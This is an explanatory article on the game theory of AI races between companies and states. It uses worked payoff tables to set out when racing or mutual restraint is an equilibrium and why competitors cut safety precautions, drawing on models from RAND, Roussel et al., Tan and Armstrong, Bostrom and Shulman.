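# The game theory of AI races: why a rival's lead draws others in, and when restraint can hold

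## Players, payoffs and equilibrium

An AI race is a contest to build more capable AI, in which each participant gains by being ahead and can move faster by accepting more danger. The participants are companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and states, above all the United States and China. Economists and political scientists study such contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An analyst leaves out nearly everything about a real rivalry except the players, the options open to each, and their payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. The analyst then works out which combinations of choices would last.

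### What the players choose and what they want

The most obvious choice a firm makes is its speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two rival AI firms, each firm sets its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds. The firm with more capability is the leader, the other is the laggard, and the gap in capability is the lead. The model starts from a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Pacing is a form of restraint, a term that covers any course slower or safer than the fastest available.

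Players also choose how much effort to put into safety. Testing and staged deployment slow a project down but make an accident less likely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) combine speed and safety into one decision. Their players are two states, and each either races towards artificial superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking) or pauses. They defend the all-or-nothing choice as closer to how governments decide. That is debatable, since governments also license, test and tax, but it makes the game small enough to fit in a table. An actor not yet competing at the frontier must first decide whether to start, a decision known as entry.

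Players want the prize, which is profit for a company and economic and military power for a state. They also want to avoid the harm they would suffer because a rival won, beyond missing the prize. A player can miss the prize without suffering much further harm. When a start-up loses a market, it closes and its staff find other jobs, whereas a state that loses to a hostile superpower may have to live under it. Roussel and colleagues express this with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at lower values some of the benefits spill over to the loser.

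The remaining item is shared disaster, a harm that falls on all actors whoever causes it. Most business risk is different, because a firm that builds a bad product loses its own money. If one state loses control of a superintelligent system, a rival that behaved carefully suffers too. Roussel and colleagues allow this harm to exceed the value of winning, and their conclusions depend heavily on how large the players believe it is.

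### Equilibrium and dominance

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definition of equilibrium that later work relies on. A set of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium if no player could do better by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise among their options.

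A game can have several equilibria. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops, but would each rather be together at either shop than alone at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't settle which one will happen. An equilibrium means only that no player can do better by changing their own choice alone, so it doesn't have to be good for anyone.

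A dominant strategy gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do. A player who has one doesn't need to guess what rivals will do, and Nash pointed out that no equilibrium can include a strategy that another one beats in every case. Dominance is therefore a strong claim to make about a real government, but people often make it. For example, critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that a state does better by racing whether or not its rival stops.

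### Four games from one table

Two actors each choose between restraint and racing. The table uses the customary letters T, R, P and S for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each cell lists the actor's own payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Actor restrains | R, R | S, T |
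| Actor races | T, S | P, P |

T is the payoff from racing alone, R from shared restraint, P from everyone racing, and S from restraining alone. If the game happens only once and the players don't randomise, only the order of these payoffs matters. A player does better by racing against a rival who restrains if T exceeds R, and against a rival who races if P exceeds S. Shared restraint is better for the players than everyone racing if R exceeds P.

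**Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S.** Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would like two caps best of all, and each must decide separately whether to hand theirs over. Say that a player's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other's cap is worth 2. If they swap, each has 2. If both keep, each has 1. Someone who keeps a cap and also receives one has 3, and someone who gives a cap away for nothing has 0. Whatever Rose does, Bill ends up better off by 1 if he keeps his cap, and the same goes for Rose. Keeping is dominant, so both finish with 1 when they could have had 2. (The name comes from another story with the same structure, about two prisoners who each gain by confessing.)

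**Deadlock (T > P > R > S).** Suppose instead that Bill and Rose each prefer the cap they already own, so that it is worth 2 and the other one is worth 1. Keeping is still dominant, so both keep, but nothing has gone wrong because neither wanted the swap. An onlooker would see the same behaviour in both games. For this reason Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on how states cooperate with no government above them, repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect deadlock when seeing a conflict, before asking why the parties missed a bargain.

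In a **stag hunt**, the payoffs rank R > T > P > S, though T and P may tie or swap places without changing the game much. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and nothing 0, so that T and P tie. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, because either hunter would do worse by switching to hares. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to the stag alone would get nothing. With these numbers, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the partner does the same is above three in four. Two hunters who both prefer the stag may therefore still end up with hares. Some writers call this an assurance game because each hunter needs enough confidence that the other will cooperate.

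In **Chicken**, the payoffs rank T > R > S > P. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves is a hero, a driver who swerves alone looks like a coward, and a crash is worst of all. Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither driver randomises, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves, and each wants it to be the other.

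A change in payoffs can turn one game into another. If R rises above T, for example, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argued that states cooperate more readily when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting, when mutual cooperation is much better for them than mutual conflict, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Researchers disagree about which of the four games an AI race is. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for the side that does it.

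### Playing more than once

So far each game has happened once. In a repeated game the same players meet again, and each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose that Bill and Rose face their original choice every week with new caps. Rose can hand hers over each week until Bill fails to do so, and then never again. If Bill keeps his cap once, he loses every later swap, and that loss can be enough to make steady swapping an equilibrium. Steady keeping is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Cooperation fails if both players know which week is the last. Neither has a later swap to lose in that week, so both keep their caps. That leaves them with nothing to lose in the week before, and so on back to the start. In chicken, repetition can do harm, because a driver may refuse to swerve in order to build a reputation for never swerving.

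The payoffs also have to stay roughly the same from one round to the next. Oye observes that yearly military budgets meet this condition well enough, but a surprise attack does not, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards and so resembles a game played once. An AI lead big enough to settle the contest would presumably be like the surprise attack. Danger can also build up from round to round. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round on its own is a deadlock, in which two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. But unsafe play adds to a risk of ruin, and if that risk can grow large enough, two safe players can expect to earn more than two unsafe ones over the whole race.

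Players weigh future payoffs by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each period of waiting. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next week counts as 9 today, and one the week after as 8.1. The factor can reflect impatience or the chance that the game ends before the next round, since the arithmetic is the same. For Bill, swapping every week is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ..., or 2/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 3 now and 1 in every later week, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.9, swapping is worth 20 and cheating 12, so Bill swaps. At δ = 0.25, swapping is worth about 2.7 and cheating about 3.3, so he keeps his cap. Oye suggests that political leaders in their last term discount the future more heavily than those who face re-election. A slow response has a similar effect to impatience, because if Rose notices a breach only after several weeks, Bill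 collects 3 in each of them.

All this assumes that Bill believes Rose's threat. He should, because once he stops handing over his cap, her best reply is to stop too. The economist Reinhard Selten formalized this idea as subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be worth following from every point the game could reach, including the points a threat is meant to prevent. Many threats fail this test, such as a driver's vow never to swerve, because the driver would still rather swerve than crash. Promises face the same test, so a promise of restraint gives little assurance if the player will gain by breaking it when the time comes. One remedy, which the economist Thomas Schelling made famous, is to remove one's own options, as a general does by burning the bridges behind his troops. The Nobel Prize committee, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005),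 adds that such a commitment works only if undoing it is impossible or would do great harm to whoever made it. Schelling also saw that threatening an enemy with only a modest chance of war may be enough to deter it. Such a threat is easier to believe because risking war is less harmful to the threatener than guaranteeing it.

### Three things people call a race

A contest with a finish line has a fixed goal and ends when one competitor reaches it. In July 2025 the US government published an AI action plan titled "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes official policy as treating AI as this kind of contest. The prospect of superintelligence fits that description best. Reaching it first would end the contest if it gave the owner a lead that nobody could close, but nobody knows whether it would. Finish lines short of superintelligence are hard to find.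 Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) saw "no clear prize or finish line", and according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, first place on benchmarks changes hands monthly and brings no durable advantage.

An arms build-up, by contrast, has no end. Each side adds to its stock because the other did. This results from what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Military AI looks like such a build-up. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities without a fixed endpoint. A state in a build-up cares about where it stands relative to its rival year after year, so a repeated game describes its situation better than a one-shot game.

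In market rivalry, companies compete for customers, several can prosper at once, and this year's loser can return with a better product. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* puts most AI development in this category, with dozens of private actors working for profit and no pair of states stockpiling weapons. That fairly describes who builds the systems, but a company that builds for profit may still build something an army wants. Stefka Schmid and three co-authors, whose findings appear in PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, see a middle ground in which economic, security and status motives mix and states rarely use their openings for cooperation.

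### Two puzzles

A large lead sometimes deters rivals and sometimes provokes them. In a contest with a finish line, a large enough lead should make a laggard give up, because further spending would be wasted. But the Lawfare article argues that racing ahead in AI often speeds competitors up, because they can copy and reverse-engineer what the leader has built. A state that fears what a winner would do to it may also have more reason to race as the leader pulls away. Each rival that enters may then change the calculation for the next.

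Actors who all prefer restraint can still fail to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma they fail because each is tempted to defect, while in the stag hunt, where that temptation is absent, suspicion that the other will defect is enough. Schelling illustrates this with an example the Nobel Prize committee quotes, in which a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot first for fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other is afraid.

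## Which game an AI race is

Anyone who calls an AI race a prisoner's dilemma is making a claim about its payoffs. An invented example shows how much changing one payoff affects which game the race is.

### A worked example

Suppose that winning is worth V = 100 to each of two rivals. If both hold back, each gets R = 50, which could stand for an even chance of winning later and safely. An actor who holds back while its rival wins suffers a cost of losing, L = 40. A disaster costs each of them D. It has a chance of 0.1 if one of them races and 0.2 if both do. If both race and nothing goes wrong, they split the prize and neither ends up at the other's mercy. That gives:

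- T = 0.9V − 0.1D = 90 − 0.1D
- P = 0.8(V/2) − 0.2D = 40 − 0.2D
- S = −0.9L − 0.1D = −36 − 0.1D

Only D is left open, and three values of it produce three different games.

| D | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | −46 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 500 | 40 | 50 | −60 | −86 | Stag hunt |
| 800 | 10 | 50 | −120 | −116 | Restraint is dominant |

The prisoner's dilemma ends at D = 400. Against a rival who holds back, racing brings 90 instead of 50, a gain of 40, at the price of 0.1D in expected disaster. Above 400 the price exceeds the gain. Restraint becomes dominant at D = 760. Against a rival who races, joining in brings 40 and avoids an expected loss of 36, but it also adds 0.1 to the chance of disaster, and above 760 that extra danger outweighs the 76. (If two racers played for the whole prize, so that one of them always suffered L, P would be lower by 16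 and restraint would be dominant from 600.)

The first cut-off does not depend on L, because L appears in neither T nor R. An online post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the same observation with a slightly different model, in which a mutual pause is worth nothing to either side. In that model, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds V/(V + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who thought the chance would have to be "well north of 50%". His figure is roughly right if disaster is only as bad as winning is good, but that assumption seems implausible when the disaster is extinction.

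Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) draw a similar line between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, the first country to build it gets A, the other gets B, and both bear a shared cost c if either accelerates. A country on the slower course has a chance x, below one half, of still beating a rival who accelerates. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is more than c, the game is the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title, and if it is less, the game is a stag hunt.

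Abraham and colleagues find chicken implausible, since in their model it would require something like a slower country being more likely to finish first. But their model uses the same c whether one country accelerates or both do, which they list among the assumptions that could change the game. The worked example at D = 300 is a prisoner's dilemma, but if the chance of disaster when both race rises from 0.2 to 0.4, T is 60, R is 50, S is −66 and P is −90. The game is then chicken, because each actor would rather lose than join a race already under way. The difference matters for policy because a reputation for recklessness helps in chicken, where it keeps the rival out, but backfires in a stag hunt, where it brings the rival in.

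### How much trust restraint needs

At D = 500 the example has two equilibria, and an actor's best choice depends on what it expects. Call q the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth qR + (1 − q)S and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is at least as good when

q ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

P − S is what an actor loses by holding back against a rival who races, here 26. R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival who would have held back, here 10. So the actor should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least 26/(26 + 10), or about 72%. Wagman (2026) makes the same point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That confidence need not come from goodwill, since an actor can dislike its rival and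 still be 90% sure that the rival is holding back.

An actor with no idea what its rival will do might put q at one half. For a symmetrical game like this one, Selten and a fellow economist, John Harsanyi, called an equilibrium risk dominant if its strategy is the better choice at those even odds. At D = 500, shared restraint gives each side 110 more than a shared race, but racing is risk dominant because restraint is the better choice only when trust exceeds 72%. The required trust falls as D grows, reaching 50% at D = 580 and 17% at D = 700. Between 400 and 580, two actors who both prefer shared restraint might still race out of caution. The definition of equilibrium doesn't imply that actors will choose the risk-dominant one, and people who know each other well may do better than risk dominance suggests, but it is a reasonable guess about what strangers will do.

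Restraint requires more trust when losing the race would do more harm. If L is 400 instead of 40, T and R are unchanged, so the game is still a stag hunt at D = 500. But S drops to −410, and the required trust rises to 97%. Fear of a rival's victory can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though in practice it may have nearly the same effect.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

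Roussel and colleagues, in their model from May 2026, ask how large the cost of disaster must be before two unequal states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. They use four variables:

- the capability gap Δ between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage W
- the cost C of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty σ, which blurs the link between capability and victory

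In the model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a state that pauses never does. "Pause" has an unusual meaning here, because even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins, and does so safely. The states are therefore choosing between a reckless route to superintelligence and a perfectly careful one. A moratorium that might last for ever, or fail to make the technology safe, would be worth less than this pause.

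When both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if the two are level. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Write p for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state then does best to pause against a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))p − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

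C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)p − 1.

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. The two thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, which the paper calls the world of Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the world of Trust, a stag hunt. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, both pause whatever they expect of each other. So if loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria.

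A lead creates a fourth world, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. With Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4, since it will probably win anyway and has little reason to gamble. The laggard keeps racing against a paused frontrunner until C reaches about 3.6. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. The model partly supports this, because a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium at C = 1.6 between equals but only at 3.6 with this lead. However, level rivals also find it much harder to pause without assurance from the other side.

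A smaller prize helps by lowering the thresholds for level states, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7. More uncertainty also helps, lowering them to about 0.8 and 2.2 at σ = 0.2. The higher σ is, the less a head start or a burst of speed affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but that fits the equations badly, because somebody always wins in them.

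The 15% is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as permanently losing control. Using 5% in the same formulas raises the first threshold for level states from 1.6 to 2.9. In the model, the two states also move only once and agree about C. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

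They also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a pause, the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration later that year, and the safety institutes that followed. This is decent evidence that people worry more about AI than they did, but weaker evidence about C. C measures the danger relative to the prize, and governments may have raised their estimate of the prize just as fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

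### Why racing might defeat its own aims

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the premises used to justify it. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They then ask what a state would face if it raced.

A state that races would first face the danger of war. A technology that could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent threatens that rival's existence, giving it reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finishes. The racing state could avoid this if its rivals hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard at this scale. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that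 there would be no time to spare for safety. Spying by rivals doesn't help the racing state much either, because they keep pace if they can steal the work and have more reason to attack if they can't. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that the risk of preventive action may rise even if the advantage isn't real, as long as adversaries perceive American AI as a severe enough threat.

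A state that avoids war still has to control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very sudden jump in capability could give a decisive advantage, since rivals would match or interrupt a gradual one. A sudden jump would also leave the least time for methods of control to catch up. Even if the superintelligence is controlled, whoever commands it could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

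Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that states face a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for shared restraint, 1 for a shared race, and 2 and 0 when only one side races. Their table gives the 2 to the side that restrains, but this is presumably a slip, because it contradicts their text and would make restraint dominant. If the 2 goes to the racer instead, the trust formula gives a threshold of 1/9, so a state does better by restraining if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is above about 11%. With payoffs like these, even very poor verification could be enough to support restraint.

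The argument has two weak points. First, Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint, but that depends on the size of the danger relative to the prize. In the worked example, the chance of disaster is 10%, which is not negligible, yet at D = 100 each side still prefers to race alone. Second, the three dangers don't matter equally to everyone. A ruler who expected to command the system personally might count concentrated power as part of the prize.

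The 11% figure also conflicts with the paper's own premise about survival. It depends on S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races, being only slightly worse than P, the payoff when both race. If states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst case, S is much worse than P, and a state would need to be almost certain of its rival's restraint before holding back itself.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, similarly conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each of the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. In the table, this requires R to exceed T for both countries, and each needs enough assurance that the other will hold back. The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that frontier development can be limited in ways that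 outsiders can verify and audit, which would provide that assurance. If so, a stag hunt is solvable. In a prisoner's dilemma, seeing the rival's restraint would not be enough, and much would depend on how fast each side could detect a breach and respond.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also call global AI competition a stag hunt. In their version, the reward for cooperating is partly commercial and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side. These benefits make R larger whether or not anyone believes AI could cause extinction, which may make the case easier to put to a sceptical government.

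### The case for racing

Some opponents of an AI pause argue against a unilateral pause when the proposal is for a bilateral one. In the satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter repeatedly proposes a bilateral pause, and the opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be suicide. In the table's terms, the supporter is offering R, the payoff when both sides pause, while the opponent is rejecting S, the payoff for pausing alone. The opponent is right that S is the worst payoff in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but the supporter hasn't proposed pausing alone.

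There are better arguments that shared restraint is a bad bet. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to greatly amplify a state's power. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. An argument against shared restraint needs at least one of four premises.

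**Disaster is unlikely.** With D = 500, racing alone beats shared restraint whenever a lone racer's chance of disaster is below about 8%. At a chance of 1%, D would have to exceed 4,900, or 49 times the prize, before restraint won. Most people would probably say extinction is far more than 49 times as bad as victory is good. But one reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make V enormous. Nobody can measure the chance of disaster. According to the same post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put it at 10% or more. If they are right, this premise fails at D = 500. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand is in a different game, but their disagreement with Amodei and Musk is about AI rather than game theory.

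If the prize is decisive, so that V rises to 1,000 while R stays at 50, racing alone beats restraint unless D exceeds 8,500. This assumes that restraint forfeits the prize. If restraint only postpones it, so that R is still half of V, the cut-off is 4,000, and the game is the original one with every number multiplied by ten. The size of the prize therefore matters less than whether restraint forfeits it.

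There are also reasons to doubt that the winner of an AI race would dominate other states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others' view that spies would soon erase any lead. If the advantage were decisive, the danger of a preventive attack would be greatest, which lowers T. However, a government that believes the advantage would be decisive may race whether or not that belief is true.

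**If a rival's victory is as bad as disaster**, with L and D both at 500, shared restraint remains an equilibrium, but S falls to −500 and the required trust rises to 98%. I think few treaties have ever created that much trust.

 

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a survival-minded state might reason from this premise. The United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control it. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it counts a Chinese victory and a loss of control as equally bad. It prefers a 10% risk to a 20% risk, so it goes ahead. This result depends heavily on the equal weighting. If China would also have a 90% chance of keeping control, going ahead is safer only if a controlled Chinese superintelligence would be at least 44% as bad as a disaster that might kill everyone. Some people would accept that figure,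 but it is a much stronger claim than that losing would be terrible.

**The rival will race anyway.** Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the most formal version of this argument. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth V to the leader, and an unsafe one does damage D to both players. If the follower gets nothing from a safe system, the leader's payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player therefore deploys first whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

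With I = 10, π = 0.9 and D = 500, each player rushes to deploy once the prize is worth more than about 11, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 67. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper figure to about 122 but does not change the lower one, so greater danger widens the region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

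Tan's algebra is right, but it covers only the case where the rival races. If a second racer adds no danger in the worked example, the chance of disaster is 0.1 whether one or both race. P − S is then 81 at every value of D, and racing is always the best reply to racing. Against a rival who holds back, however, D still counts in full, and shared restraint is still an equilibrium when D is above 400. At D = 500, the required trust is an 89% chance that the rival will hold back. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, and says that his own model applies once the opponent's acceleration is the default. Which model fits therefore depends on whether the rival is already committed to racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

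### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far, both actors have had the same D. Suppose instead that one puts it at 500 and the other at 100, and that each knows the other's view. The unworried actor races whatever the other does. The worried actor would prefer that both hold back, but against a racer it gets −60 by racing and −86 by holding back, so it races too, even if its higher estimate is correct. If the worried actor puts D at 900, it holds back even against a racer, and the unworried one races alone.

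Actors may also disagree about whose work is more dangerous. Tan shows that a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, worth D times the difference between the two chances of safety. If it rates itself 90% safe and its rival 70%, and D is 500, this "saviour premium" is 100, as much as the whole prize in the worked example. If both players think this way, at least one of them is wrong. Here a higher D speeds up the race, so the player most afraid of a disaster may be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

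Two actors who agree on D may still race if neither knows that they agree. Suppose both put D at 500, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other puts it at 100. An actor who put D at 100 would certainly race, so each sees at most a 70% chance that the other will hold back. The required trust is 72%, so both race. Washington and Beijing would therefore each have to know that the other was also convinced of the danger, which is why Abraham and colleagues want the two countries to share information about the risks as well as verify each other's conduct.

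## Why competitors cut safety for speed

In the games so far, an actor that decided to race took the chance of disaster as given. Real developers partly choose that chance, for example by deciding how long to test a system before releasing it. A developer that wants to win has a reason to test less, and how much less depends largely on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them.

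### How a laggard limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off, which several later papers extend or dispute. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

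Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. The leader picks a safety level s. If the second team lets it win, the second team can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, it has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, and then it can expect about s − d. It prefers to undercut the leader if

s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

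The leader can keep a safety level of at most d/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. At that level the second team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting, so it has no reason to undercut. But the leader's AI still causes a disaster 60% of the time. With the same lead and enmity of only 0.2, the limit is 1 and the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result.

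This calculation includes the second team's enmity but not the leader's. Even a leader that didn't mind losing at all would stay at 0.4, because if it were any more careful, the second team would win with a safety level of only 0.2. The leader can therefore cut corners unselfishly, to keep a less careful rival from winning.

If the two teams are exactly level, d is 0 and so is the limit, however slight their enmity. Each team can win outright by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until they take none. Neither can then do better by changing alone, since a team that became careful would lose to the one that didn't. This result is hard to believe for real developers at low enmity. It comes from the assumption that the higher score always wins, which means that even a tiny cut in safety is certain to change the winner.

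The model also assumes that safety always reduces performance. A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that developers would have to make their systems safe in at least some respects for them to be effective in the real world. Customers do pay for reliability, and research that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful. Suppose these benefits restore half of the performance a team gives up for safety. A laggard then has to cut its safety by twice as much to close the same gap, so the leader's limit doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If the benefits restored all of the lost performance, there would be no trade-off and no reason to cut safety.

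Competition can push companies to make AI systems safer, but only in ways that are profitable. Customers can tell whether a system gives wrong answers or leaks data, but they can hardly tell whether it has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and most of that harm would fall on other people anyway. Competition may therefore produce systems that are pleasant to use and well behaved every day while leaving rare disasters as likely as before.

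Safety research can make things worse if it reduces the penalty for carelessness. Suppose a discovery gives even a team that takes no precautions a 10% chance of success, and full precautions still raise that chance to 100%. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's chance of success falls from 40% to 36%. Because cutting corners is now less dangerous, the second team is more willing to do it, and the leader has to drop enough precautions to outweigh the discovery's benefit. In this example, the discovery improves the outcome only if it gives a team without precautions more than a 25% chance of success. In a race, research that makes precautions less of a delay is therefore more clearly helpful than research that makes skipping them less dangerous.

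### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 0.5. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, ability matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

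| Teams | μ | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure capability and safety on one scale. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut the most, so a reckless team wins only if all of its rivals are weak too. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close. At μ = 4, a close finish is more likely than a field of weak teams, so it is safer for teams to know only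 their own capabilities than to know everyone's. The reverse is true at μ = 1 with moderate enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues' summary, that information increases the risk, is too strong for the choice between openness and secrecy, as their own formulas show. No government could ever have arranged complete ignorance, either. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 came close to it, because people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. That is much less true now that companies compare benchmark scores every month.

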